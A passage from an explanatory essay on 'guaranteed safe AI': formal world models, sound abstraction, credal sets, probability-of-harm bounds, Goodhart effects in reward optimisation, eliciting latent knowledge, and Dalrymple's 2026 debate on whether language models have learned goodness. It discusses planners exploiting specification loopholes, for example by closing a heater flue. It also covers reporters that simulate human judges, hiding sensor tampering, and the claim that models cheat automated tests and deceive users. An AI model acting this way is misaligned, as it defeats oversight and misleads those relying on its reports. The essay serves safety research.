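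The repaired latent also contains random noise, while the 2025 translation theorem concerns latents that an observer can calculate from each part. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a good noisy latent exists, a good calculable one does too, but the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* reports a solution for Gaussian systems and adds that the remaining hard case is close to the tiny-mixtures example, where Gaussian methods do not work.

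### Sound abstraction

Computer scientists who verify programs have long used simplified models that are reliable in every case. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out a general theory of such models, called abstract interpretation. To check whether a program can ever divide by zero, an analyst calculates with sets of values, such as "between 3 and 8", instead of running the program on every input. Each set must contain every value that could occur.

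Each state of the simple model stands for a set of detailed states. Suppose *s* is in the set for *a*, and the detailed model can go from *s* to *s*′ in one step. The abstraction is sound if, in every such case, the simple model can go from *a* to a state whose set contains *s*′. Dalrymple and colleagues adapt this condition to models with probabilities, and let a detailed state belong to more than one set.

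The simple model is then an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every trajectory the detailed model allows, and possibly more. If no trajectory of the simple model violates a safety feature, no trajectory of the detailed model does either. But a violation in the simple model does not imply one in the detailed model, because it may occur only on extra trajectories that cannot really happen.

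Soundness does not depend on how often a trajectory occurs. A summary of the building that records only *T* and treats death from gas as impossible is nearly natural but not sound, because it excludes a trajectory with a probability of one in a million. The statement "anything may happen next" is sound, but nobody could prove anything useful from it. A verifier needs a simple model that includes every real trajectory and few others.

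### Removing a false alarm from the ventilation model

Counterexample-guided refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues described in 2000, is a standard way to find such a model. The verifier starts with a very coarse abstraction and adds detail only when a false alarm shows the need for it. These false alarms come from the simplified model, not the safety feature.

In the ventilation example, the oxygen percentage *p* must stay at 19.5 or above. Breathing lowers *p* by 0.1 to 0.3 points an hour, and the fan adds 0.4 (up to the ceiling of 20.9) whenever the hourly reading is below 20.5. Suppose the first abstraction has only two states, "acceptable" (19.5 to 20.9) and "low" (below 19.5), and leaves out the fan's setting. To be sound, it must allow for the fan being on or off, so *p* may change by anything from −0.3 to +0.3 in an hour.

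The verifier now searches for a way to reach "low" and finds that *p* can fall from 19.6 to 19.3 if the fan is off. It then tries to reproduce this step in the detailed model. There the controller switches the fan on because 19.6 is below 20.5, and *p* rises to at least 19.7. The detailed model does not allow the step, so the alarm is false.

The failed step shows which detail was missing, namely that the fan's setting depends on *p*. The verifier splits the "acceptable" state at 20.5, records the fan's setting in each half, and searches again.

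| Model | Oxygen now | Fan | Oxygen an hour later | Can it fall below 19.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.5 to 20.9 | On or off | 19.2 to 20.9 | Yes |
| Refined | 20.5 to 20.9 | Off | 20.2 to 20.8 | No |
| Refined | 19.5 to just under 20.5 | On | 19.6 to just under 20.8 | No |

No path leads to "low" any more, so the controller is safe in the refined model and therefore in the detailed one. The proof needs only three states, although *p* can take infinitely many values.

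Some alarms remain after the check. If breathing can lower *p* by 0.5 points an hour, more than the fan adds, the detailed model allows the violation too. The engineers must then install a stronger fan or find evidence for a narrower range.

Refinement stops when no violation remains, but for complicated systems it may never stop, or may add so many states that nobody can read the result. It also corrects only over-caution, because it adds detail only in response to apparent violations of the feature. If the only feature is about oxygen, refinement will not add carbon monoxide to the model, because a lethal amount can be far too small to bring oxygen below 19.5 per cent.

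### Over-approximation "if feasible"

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model itself to be an over-approximation, but only "if feasible". They need the qualification because every extra possibility the model allows makes it harder to find a policy that passes.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0 to Level 5, and the top levels show how demanding full soundness would be. At Level 3, human experts have completely audited a set of probabilistic causal models. At Level 4, the models come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world. Dalrymple's 2022 plan, in which experts review what AI systems draft, is closest to Level 3, so its soundness depends on whether the reviewers notice omissions.

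A Level 4 model would remove much of that dependence, but it would require immense computation, and the specification would have to keep the AI system within conditions where current theories of physics are known to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building the model in layers, just as scientists treat a fluid as a collection of molecules and each molecule as a collection of atoms. They expect real systems to mix levels, using the strictest for sensors, for example, and a weaker one for social life.

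A perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict that carbon monoxide is deadly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out in a footnote that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. People have to learn these facts from observation, and the model has to allow for a range of possibilities where observations are missing.

Some people object that the world is too complex to model. Proponents of formal world models reply that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This is a good argument that a model can accurately predict what happens when a plan goes as intended, but a sound model must also cover what happens when the plan goes wrong.

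### The worst case over two models

A credal set applies the same caution to probabilities. Suppose engineers have two models of the building's equipment and cannot decide between them. If ventilation fails, *p* falls to 17 and the feature to −2.5. Otherwise the feature stays at 0. An electric fan fails with probability 0.01 in the first model and 0.2 in the second. Open windows fail, for lack of wind, with probability 0.05 in the first and 0.06 in the second.

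The expected value of the feature with the electric fan is 0.01 × −2.5 = −0.025 in the first model and 0.2 × −2.5 = −0.5 in the second. The credal set contains these two models and all their mixtures. A mixture that gives the first model weight *w* has the expected value

−0.025*w* − 0.5(1 − *w*),

which is lowest at *w* = 0. An expectation over a mixture always lies between the expectations in its ingredients, so the verifier only has to check the two original models. The worst-case expectation for the fan is −0.5. The table adds a third policy, a petrol-driven fan that never fails but whose exhaust brings the air in the building to 1 per cent carbon monoxide.

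| Policy | First model | Second model | Average, with 90% weight on the first | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric fan | −0.025 | −0.5 | −0.07 | −0.5 |
| Open windows | −0.125 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Petrol-driven fan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule works as intended for a choice between the first two policies. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the first model and averages over both would choose the electric fan, and would do badly if the second model were right. Under the worst-case rule, they would choose the windows, which are almost equally good in both models.

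The same rule prefers the petrol-driven fan to either of them. Carbon monoxide at 1 per cent displaces 1 per cent of the normal air, so the oxygen percentage is 20.9 × 0.99, or about 20.7. That is above 19.5, so the feature is min(0, 20.7 − 19.5) = 0, but people who breathe this air die within minutes. The verifier gives the policy a perfect score in both models, and would do so in any other model, because a feature that equals 0 on a trajectory contributes 0 whatever the trajectory's probability. Adding distributions to a credal set protects against wrong probabilities but can't correct a feature that doesn't measure the harm.

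A commenter who restated davidad's plan hoped that, for any harmful trick an AI system might try, at least one model in the convex set would show the trick in its high-level variables. The policy would then fail in the worst case. This works only if the specification refers to a variable in which the harm appears. Carbon monoxide displaces oxygen in the blood, so a feature based on blood oxygen would detect it. That feature would miss cyanide, which stops cells from using the oxygen the blood delivers. A feature that counts deaths would detect both, but then the verifier depends on the world model to predict deaths.

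That feature makes the credal set much more useful. If nobody knows whether a new gas is toxic, the set can include a model in which it kills, and any policy that releases the gas will fail. The reviewers have to include such a model for every substance they know too little about. The more they include, the fewer useful policies remain, since most industrial activity releases something whose effects are not completely known.

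### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

Some of these pessimistic models are far less plausible than others, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to take account of this. Their system has many theories about the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. To judge an action, it looks for a theory that is both plausible and alarming, which means one with a high value of

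P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

The probability of harm in that theory serves as the bound, and a guard rejects the action if the bound is too high.

Suppose there are three theories with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and that an action causes harm with probability 0.001 under the first, 0.2 under the second and 0.9 under the third. Multiplying each theory's probability by its harm probability gives 0.0009, 0.018 and 0.009. The second product is the largest, so the bound is the second theory's harm probability, 0.2. The weighted average across all three theories is about 0.028, roughly a seventh of the bound.

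If the first or second theory is true, the real risk is at most 0.2, but if the third is true, it is 0.9 and the bound fails. Because of how the system selects a theory, the bound is certain to hold if the true theory is at least as probable as the selected one. With enough independent observations, the true theory should become far more probable than the others, provided it was among the candidates at the start. For data that are not independent, Bengio and colleagues prove weaker results that use the highest risk given by any theory that remains plausible enough.

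Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues accept guarantees of this general kind when a full proof is out of reach. For example, they allow an upper bound on the probability of harm to be estimated, as long as the estimate becomes more accurate with more computation. This is a more practical form of caution than taking every imaginable model equally seriously. But it is weakest early on, when there is little evidence about an unfamiliar danger and the true theory may still have a low probability.

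The bound also takes the definition of harm as given. If "harm" means oxygen below 19.5 per cent, every theory gives the petrol-driven fan a risk of 0, so the bound is also 0. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a distribution over them. A guard could then reject an action if its likely result counts as harm under any plausible definition. If the definitions covered air oxygen, blood oxygen and survival, it would reject the petrol-driven fan. Someone still has to include a suitable definition, just as someone has to include the true theory among the candidates.

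### Natural, sound and usable at once

In simple cases one abstraction can meet all three demands. Take the building's two equal halls again, and suppose the controller reads only their average oxygen, *p*. If the air mixes well, *p* is close to a natural latent. By itself it doesn't reveal whether one hall is dangerously low, but since neither hall can exceed 20.9, the worse hall must have at least

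2*p* − 20.9.

To keep this at 19.5 or above, *p* must stay at 20.2 or above. The controller keeps it there because it leaves the fan off only when *p* is at least 20.5, and *p* then falls by at most 0.3. When the fan is on, neither hall loses oxygen. So people can get a sound guarantee for both halls from a single natural variable if they raise the limit from 19.5 to 20.2.

With ten halls, the same method guarantees only that the worst hall has at least 10*p* − 9 × 20.9, which is 13.9 when *p* is 20.2. Guaranteeing safety would require an average of at least 20.76, which the controller can't maintain. The engineers could instead track the lowest reading among the ten halls, which would make the proof easy. But that reading is not a natural latent when the halls mix poorly, because nobody can work it out from the air in another hall. Natural latents consist of what the parts of a system have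 in common, so they can miss the one part that differs from the rest, and safety often depends on that part.

A compromise is to keep the average and add a proven limit on how far any hall can depart from it. If no hall is ever more than 0.5 points below the average, an average of 20.2 guarantees at least 19.7 in every hall. The natural variable keeps the description short and the limit makes it sound, but someone has to establish the limit by studying the detailed model or installing more sensors.

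*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (August 2024) contains the closest general result about natural latents, a theorem about a latent that is natural over a mixture of several distributions. The original motive was to understand what the redness of a marker and the redness of a car have in common. If a latent stays natural over a mix of photographs of red cars and red apples, whatever the proportions, it can't be about cars in particular, but it could be redness.

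The theorem requires that small changes in the mixture's weights do not change the latent's errors, at least to a first approximation. If the latent's error over the whole mixture is ε, its error over a component with weight α is then at most ε/α. For a disaster with a weight of one in a million, this is the same useless limit as before, but the modellers can choose other weights. If they give ordinary days and the disaster a weight of one half each, and a latent passes with an error of 0.001 bits, its error in the disaster is at most 0.002 bits.

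This suggests a practical test of whether the variables in a formal world model remain natural when simulated disasters make up a large share of the data. The temperature *T* would fail, because a leak that happens half the time carries one bit of information, and a search for natural latents would have to keep *Z*. The test still averages within each disaster, so it does not replace a proof that covers every trajectory. It also applies only to disasters that the modellers have included in the data.

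## What happens when a planner searches for plans that satisfy the specification

A planner makes any disaster that the modellers overlooked more dangerous because it searches enormous numbers of plans for the one that scores best, rather than picking one at random. The chosen plan may score best because it does something nobody wrote a rule against.

Suppose the controller of the ventilated building also runs a gas heater, and the owners want to save energy. The planner considers a million plans, all of which keep the oxygen feature at 0. Ten of them close the heater's flue, so that carbon monoxide leaks into the building and kills the occupants. If the planner picked a plan at random, the occupants would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. The risk would be just as small if the planner picked the plan that saved the most energy, provided that closing the flue had no effect on energy use.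 But closing the flue keeps heat in, and the fan can stay off once the occupants are dead, because they no longer use up oxygen. If the ten harmful plans therefore save more energy than all the others, the planner picks one of them. The verifier approves it because the oxygen percentage never falls below 19.5.

### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions a program that learned to earn a high score in a racing game without completing the course. In the extremal form of the law, the measure agrees well with the goal in ordinary cases, but not in the unusual cases that score highest. The oxygen percentage is a good sign that people can breathe safely in most buildings, but not in one with a closed flue.

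Kwa and colleagues studied a common safeguard against this. Developers often train a language model to earn a reward that another network has learned from people's ratings. The learned reward is never quite right, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. Training then maximises

E[*R*(π)] − β D(π ‖ π₀),

where *R* is the reward, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as *R* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of the text and *X* is the error, and ask whether the penalty is enough to make *V* high.

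The answer depends on how often the error is extremely large. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *x* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*, for example as *x*⁻³. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model and has a finite average, then for any target reward and any positive limit on divergence, some policy has an average reward above the target and a divergence below the limit. If *V* is light-tailed, a small enough divergence leaves its average almost unchanged. The average reward can therefore grow without limit while the average true value barely changes, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart".

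For example, suppose the original model produces text with a reward above *x* with probability *x*⁻³. A new policy produces text with a reward above a million with probability 1 in 100,000, and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more. It increases the probability of such text from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of about 2⁴³, so the divergence is about 43/100,000, or 0.0004 bits. If the original probability had been e⁻ˣ, the divergence would have been about 14 bits.

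For language models, the theorem assumes that each word the model adds determines the next state exactly and that the reward depends only on the finished text. The error need not be independent of the true value. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

Stronger assumptions give a reassuring result. If *V* and *X* are independent and light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, then *V* grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. This can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues describe a light-tailed error that averages 0 for every value of *V* but is nonzero only when *V* is close to average. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from the error, and *V* stays close to average.

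Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open-source reward models, and most of the distributions looked light-tailed. Other researchers had nevertheless found that optimising hard against small reward models makes true performance worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors were not independent of the true value.

### A limit in place of a reward

The theorem does not apply directly to Dalrymple's safety features because they can't exceed 0, and a reward with an upper limit rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues warn that limits can also distort a reward. For example, a stock-trading program whose reward must stay between -1 and 1 may have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a moderate one. Dalrymple's features have no lower limit, so they can still give worse outcomes lower scores.

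A limit on the feature does not help if the planner ranks the permitted plans by something else. The flue example can occur without a heavy tail, as long as there is a plan whose feature is wrongly 0 and which saves more energy than the rest. Dalrymple's remedy is to remove the ranking by turning the energy goal into another feature with a maximum of 0, such as "save at least 14 per cent". The planner could then stop at any plan that met it.

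The table shows how much this helps if the 999,990 ordinary plans save an average of 10 per cent of the building's energy and the ten harmful ones save an average of 20 per cent. Savings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Required saving | Ordinary plans that reach it | Harmful plans that reach it | Chance that a random choice among them kills |
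|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 500,000 | 10 | 0.002% |
| 14% | about 22,700 | 10 | 0.04% |
| 16% | about 1,350 | 9.8 on average | 0.7% |
| 18% | about 32 | 8.4 on average | 21% |
| The most any plan saves | – | – | over 99% |

A modest target keeps the risk low, but a demanding one is almost as dangerous as maximisation. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result for a system that picks at random among plans scoring above a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the chosen plans approaches the average with no selection.

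This is a concern for Dalrymple's plan because few plans would end the acute risk period. A learning algorithm also doesn't choose at random among the plans that would. Whether it tends to find the harmful ones first depends on how it searches, and a limit on the features doesn't control the search.

### Two demands on the credal set

A comment under davidad's 2022 post restates part of his plan as an attempt to solve a well-known test problem, in which an AI system must put two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate without any other large effect. In this plan, people build a world model with quantum chemistry at the bottom and strawberries and plates at the top. They interpret it cautiously, as a convex set of models that they hope contains something close to reality. An untrusted but capable system then searches for a policy, along with a proof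 that in every model in the set, the policy has a high probability of doing the task and nothing else that people would notice.

The set of models must be wide enough that every harmful policy fails in at least one of them, but narrow enough that some useful policy passes in all of them.

A harmful policy fails the specification only if it does something visible in the high-level variables that people can read. Damage that appears only as an odd arrangement of molecules would not violate a rule about strawberries and plates.

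Suppose the building's engineers don't know whether a closed flue leaks. They include one model in which it doesn't and another in which it does, and they write a feature that counts deaths. Closing the flue fails in the second model, while lowering the heating slightly passes in both and still saves energy, so both demands hold. But this works only because somebody thought of the flue. Suppose the heater's insulation also gives off poisonous fumes when it gets very hot, which neither model includes. A plan that runs the heater at full power for an hour each night, when electricity for its blower is cheap, would pass and might kill the occupants. The engineers could add a model in which any warm object may give off poison, but then no plan that heats the building would pass.

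The commenter was summarising the idea, not defending it, and named two obvious difficulties. Finding such a policy may amount to building and aligning a general AI system, and the search for the policy will put "adversarial pressure" on the theorem by finding any gap that makes the proof easier. The commenter still thought such a logical statement would be valuable, even if it could not withstand a superintelligent adversary.

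The author asked for a small worked example, and Dalrymple agreed that one should be possible. It would have to show a new, milder kind of optimisation that neither improves without end nor merely stops at "good enough". In April 2023 the example was still only planned. Kolly and Segerie listed a toy version of Super Mario with credal sets as a project for later that year, to be followed by a model of electricity grids, and they knew of no earlier simulation of this kind. A playable toy would show that the computation is feasible, but to meet the commenter's request it would also have to make harmful policies fail, preferably including some that its designers had not foreseen.

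### The guarded diamond

Searching for plans also causes trouble when people judge the plans by what sensors will show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a camera's video so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search then finds actions whose predicted video people like.

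Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predicted video looks perfect, so the search scores that sequence highly. The predictor must represent the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. Getting the system to report such information honestly is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

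One could train an extra part of the network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", using simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on these cases. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and answers from that. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. They differ only in cases that would fool a person, which people cannot label correctly. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has stolen it, and the human simulator must give the same answer in both.

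Christiano and colleagues tried to separate the two reporters with better training data. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the outcome truthfully. But a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could invent, would also get these cases right. AI assistants could teach people more science, which would widen the range of cases they can label. This still fails if the system exploits an effect in transistors that no human theory includes and that corrupts the camera's memory in conditions that look harmless. Learning by trial and error on data may find such effects with less computation than science that people can follow.

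*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this difficulty. In its model, an evaluator rewards an agent whenever the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent imitates the evaluator instead of reporting what it believes. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the result may still be an imitator if the evaluator would make a mistake in some other situation and the training method does not favor some equally capable agents over others.

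The theorem does not cover methods that inspect the agent's internal activity or that favour honest agents for some other reason. It also assumes that the agent and the people use the same variables, so the pointers problem is an additional difficulty.

### What a readable model avoids

If a formal world model has a variable for the diamond's position, the safety feature can refer to that variable instead of the video, so nobody needs a reporter. When a plan involves tampering with the camera, the video in the trajectory shows a diamond while the real one is in the thief's bag, so the verifier rejects the plan. In a footnote to his 2022 post, davidad claims that checking policies against the whole world model therefore already rules out tampering with sensors.

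He adds that the planner would get all its information from the formal model. This is a further protection, because a planner that has no access to the fact about transistors can't design an attack around it. But the planner can still choose a harmful plan without representing the harm. If the model includes heat but not carbon monoxide, the planner will choose to close the flue, because in the model this saves heat and has no downside.

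The separation is also not completely strict. Kolly and Segerie explain that language models would suggest initial ideas for policies, which training would then refine. These ideas could depend on things the language models have learned but the formal model may omit. A policy that exploits the transistors would pass verification, because in the formal model the memory stays intact and the diamond stays in the vault.

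In that case the formal model gives the same wrong answer as the human simulator, because both include only what people have understood. If the AI systems that drafted the model had learned about the transistors but left them out, the reviewers would need a way to get that information from those systems, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge would have moved from the planner to the systems that write the model.

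Dalrymple expected few gaps of this kind in physics. He thought existing data mostly do not settle the field's open questions, so even a very capable system could not infer the answers. He allowed that people might need to patch some holes where a system could infer that reality differs from the best available theory. This is plausible for fundamental physics, but the toxicity of an insulating material is not an open question in physics. Somebody may already know about it, and the model may omit it only because nobody thought it worth including.

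### AI systems that look for loopholes

Dalrymple's first defence against gaps in the specification is to have AI systems search for trajectories that satisfy every rule but people would condemn. In the building example, a reviewer who inspected 1,000 of the million plans, chosen at random, would have a 1 per cent chance of seeing one of the ten harmful plans. An AI system that searched for the largest energy savings would find one at once. The search for loopholes should therefore use the planner's own goal and at least as much computing power as the planner. Otherwise, the planner may find a loophole that the search missed.

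This defence works well if the world model includes carbon monoxide and only the specification omits it. People would see a trajectory in which everyone dies and add a rule to the specification. The defence fails if the model also omits carbon monoxide, because then no trajectory shows anyone dying of it.

The search also depends on a model that predicts what people would condemn. If developers train this model on reviewers' verdicts, the theorem of Friedl and colleagues suggests that it may learn to predict those verdicts instead of recognising harm. It would then miss any harm the reviewers miss. For example, both might fail to flag a trajectory in which people gladly hand over one decision after another.

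### Pessimistic simulation

During training, a simulator would show the policy the worst outcomes that the model allows. The proposed method for finding them, branch and bound, divides the unknown quantities into ranges and calculates a guaranteed limit on how bad the outcome can be in each range. It discards every range that cannot contain the worst case and divides the others further. For example, if breathing lowers oxygen by 0.1 to 0.3 points an hour, the simulator might show that the lower half of the range can't produce the lowest oxygen reading, and then examine only the upper half. AI systems would choose which range to divide next, and their choices would affect only the speed of the calculation.

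The final check covers the whole policy, not just the situations that arose in training. It would therefore expose a policy that behaved well in training but would pursue a different goal elsewhere, provided that this led to a violation in the model. This is an important advantage over training on behaviour alone, which cannot rule out such a policy. The check may be hard to do at scale. Kolly and Segerie reported in 2023 that the size of neural networks that could be verified had grown from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, but that checks on trained agents still worked only in simple environments.

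More pessimism does not help if the only feature is about oxygen, because the closed flue leaves that feature at 0 in every simulation.

### Time limits

Dalrymple also wanted each policy to stop after a fixed period. One way to do this is to make the reward negative after a deadline. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for each hour it works in the first week (168 hours) and loses 1 point for each hour after that. Working for 170 hours earns 166 points, so the best policy stops at 168 hours. Kolly and Segerie quote a description of this as a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button, because people can't use it to stop the system early. They suggest perhaps a week for the policy in charge and a minute for the narrow agents it directs. In his original post, Dalrymple imagined decades for the top-level policy.

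A deadline removes a reason to seize power for use in the distant future, since the policy gains nothing after the deadline. But it doesn't prevent harm that happens quickly, such as carbon monoxide poisoning, which can kill within an hour.

The specification can also miss slow harm. If the features cover only the week in which the policy acts, and the policy releases a virus that kills after a month, every feature about deaths stays at 0. The modellers could let the policy act for a week and apply the features to the following ten years, but the guarantee weakens over such a long horizon. Kolly and Segerie hope that people could restart the process if they disliked the result at the deadline, but this requires people to be still alive and in control.

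### Bounded tasks

Kolly and Segerie list further limits on policies. A policy could be restricted to one place or one level of detail, or it could leave complicated perception and movement to smaller systems. Several policies might have to agree before acting, like the triple computers in aircraft. A policy might also have to respect the boundaries of existing living things, which requires a good definition of a boundary.

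A narrow task reduces the number of plans a planner can choose from. If 1 in 100,000 plans is harmful and a task allows only 1,000 plans, there is about a 99 per cent chance that none of them is harmful. This assumes that harmful plans are no more common in the narrow task than elsewhere.

Tasks that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. One agent might seal the windows to keep heat in, and another might light a heater that is safe only with the windows open. Both agents meet their specifications, and the occupants die as a result. The policy in charge of the agents could prevent this only if its own model includes the interaction. That model covers more of the world in less detail than the agents' models do, so it is the most likely to omit the interaction.

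Agreement among several policies helps if they make different mistakes. If three policies each approve a harmful action with probability 0.01, and their errors are independent, all three approve it with probability one in a million. If they approve it because they share a world model that omits carbon monoxide, the probability that all three approve it stays at 0.01.

### Would failures show before deployment?

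Dalrymple expected people to discover any false hypothesis before deploying the system. Whether this holds for a gap in the specification depends on what a team can conclude when its search finds nothing. If the team inspects a million plans at random and finds no harmful one, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 plans in a million are harmful. But if the planner then searches a billion plans, as many as 3,000 of them could be harmful, and the planner will choose a harmful plan if any of these scores highest. A search directed at loopholes gives better evidence, but no comparable bound, because nobody knows how the planner's search will differ from it.

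People have one more chance to notice a mistake when they examine the finished policy, because they can use knowledge that the formal model lacks. For example, a heating engineer who read that the controller would close the flue of a burning heater would object at once. This check works as long as people can follow the plan. But Dalrymple's design requires people to understand the world model, not the policy, so the engineer might never learn that the plan involves the flue.

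## Learned concepts of good and harm in place of a formal definition

Language models have learned from human writing much of the knowledge that would lead a heating engineer to object to closing the flue. Dalrymple has come to think that they have also learned what makes an outcome good or bad. If so, people might rely on that knowledge instead of writing property *Q* by hand.

### Dalrymple's change of mind

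He explained his new view in January 2026 in *Dialogue*, an unedited debate with Gabriel Alfour, and in a conversation that Vals published as *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He thinks that at some level of ability between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models "grokked" the natural abstraction of what it means to be good, and that they no longer merely mirror human values. Grokking a concept means grasping the rule behind the examples. He says a student who has grokked differentiation can still fail an exam question, but makes different mistakes from students who haven't and is more likely to improve with practice.

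As a boy, Dalrymple believed that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. He gave up this belief after AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games, beat an earlier version that had studied them. This suggested that a system could acquire dangerous skills without any human values. He still thinks that is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to build a capable system is to have it learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent, and that such a system learns the concept of goodness along with the others.

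He described how this might work in a summer 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. People are fairly good on average, so a model that learns from their writing starts with a slight inclination towards good. Later training can strengthen or weaken it. If the model grades its own answers against written principles, he expects it to become steadily better. If the reward comes from an automatic test, the model sometimes earns it by cheating, and training then strengthens a general tendency to deceive. He blames this kind of training for the behaviour of OpenAI's o3, which he calls a "pathological liar" and contrasts with Opus 4.5.

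He therefore favours letting models do more to improve themselves, which he would once have considered reckless. He thinks current models are in the right "basin", meaning that they would probably end up good if they kept reflecting on and revising their own values, but he doesn't claim that they are good already. He distinguishes between a model that has learned the concept of good, one that acts on it by default, and one that acts on it even when somebody tries to interfere. He told Alfour that models still often try to deceive their users and do not act on the concept robustly. He blames this partly on training and partly on hostile instructions that companies place before a conversation, such as threats about "critical errors".

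In January he put the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent and called it unacceptable. By the summer his estimate was below 5 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent in 2022, and he divided it into five dangers of about one percentage point each. These are that he is wrong about minds converging on wisdom, that solar farms displace farmland people need, that someone releases an engineered disease, that a country starts a war because it overestimates its military AI, and that two powerful but violent coalitions fight each other.

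One percentage point of risk is very little to allow for the possibility that the whole theory is wrong. If a wrong theory would lead to catastrophe half the time, he must be 98 per cent sure the theory is right. Even so, he says a better coordinated humanity should pause for about 12 years and bring the risk down to about 2 per cent. He recommends going ahead because he thinks such a pause is politically impossible and because freely available models are already close to dangerous abilities.

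### What the abstraction is meant to be

Dalrymple learned the phrase "natural abstraction" from Wentworth in person, but he doesn't try to show in either dialogue that goodness meets the conditions for a natural latent. His own foundation for goodness is more speculative. He imagines minds in many possible worlds. These minds cannot communicate, but they can reason about and simulate one another. He thinks the largest group of them would still settle on a common policy, much as two people who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. On this view, good conduct is whatever that group favours.

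He infers that the policy must be easy to work out, because otherwise the minds would not all find it. It must leave nobody worse off, because no one can use force against another possible world. It must also value diversity and the exchange of information, because a simulated world is worth visiting only for what the visitors could not have specified in advance. He summarises the result as flourishing that benefits some without harming others.

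A commenter on Vals's post called the theory "only a promissory note". Nobody has defined the largest coalition precisely, shown that its policy is compatible with human flourishing in the near future, or shown that current AI development leads towards systems that would want to join it.

Dalrymple also has an argument that does not depend on other worlds. Ancient Chinese and Babylonian mathematicians found the same quadratic equation because it is true, and he thinks cultures have found similar moral principles because those principles help groups cooperate and prosper. He sees a common structure in the deepest ideas of different wisdom traditions. This resembles Wentworth's redundancy condition, since an observer could recover the same principles from several separate bodies of text.

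But the traditions all come from one species, so what they have in common could be a truth that any mind would find, or just human social instincts. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shapes at least some human values in a way that undermines them. For example, a value that spread because it helped groups win wars may be widely shared without being right. Dalrymple needs a reason, other than the success of the cultures that hold such values, to think that cultural evolution corrects them instead of entrenching them.

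Vals objected that people disagree about ethics. Dalrymple replied that physicists disagree about how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, yet nobody concludes that there are no laws of physics. The analogy shows that disagreement does not refute his view, but it includes no ethical equivalent of the experiments on which physicists already agree.

### Alfour's case

Alfour believes that neither people nor language models have found a natural abstraction of goodness. People reason well about morality only in narrow areas close to their ordinary experience, and both their intuitions and their moral theories fail badly elsewhere. He expects that anyone who had discovered goodness could say which constitutions are better, how to settle disputes over abortion and embryo selection, and what someone with power over everyone else should do. He does not think language models help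 much with any of these questions.

Dalrymple offered answers to the challenge. On abortion, he said that a fetus has almost no moral weight in the first weeks, and that this weight grows during development and becomes extremely great once the fetus could survive independently. Alfour objected to "almost no moral weight" because many people feel that weight strongly. He also doubted that the ability to survive independently marks a moral boundary, since a baby would not survive without its parents either. Dalrymple partly agreed. The exchange did not show that two careful people with access to the same models would reach the same answers.

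They then discussed what the world would look like if goodness were natural but difficult. Dalrymple compared it to integration, which has a simple definition but requires many apparently unrelated tricks. Alfour replied that there should then be an agreed definition, standard tools for standard problems, and whole classes of moral problems with known solutions. Dalrymple suggested the right to life, the rule of law and progress in animal welfare as solutions, and pointed out that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before they defined the integral. Alfour thought that rights had too many exceptions to count as solutions. He also thought that the failure of existing methods was evidence about the subject itself, much as the fact that a conjecture has long gone unsolved suggests that it is hard.

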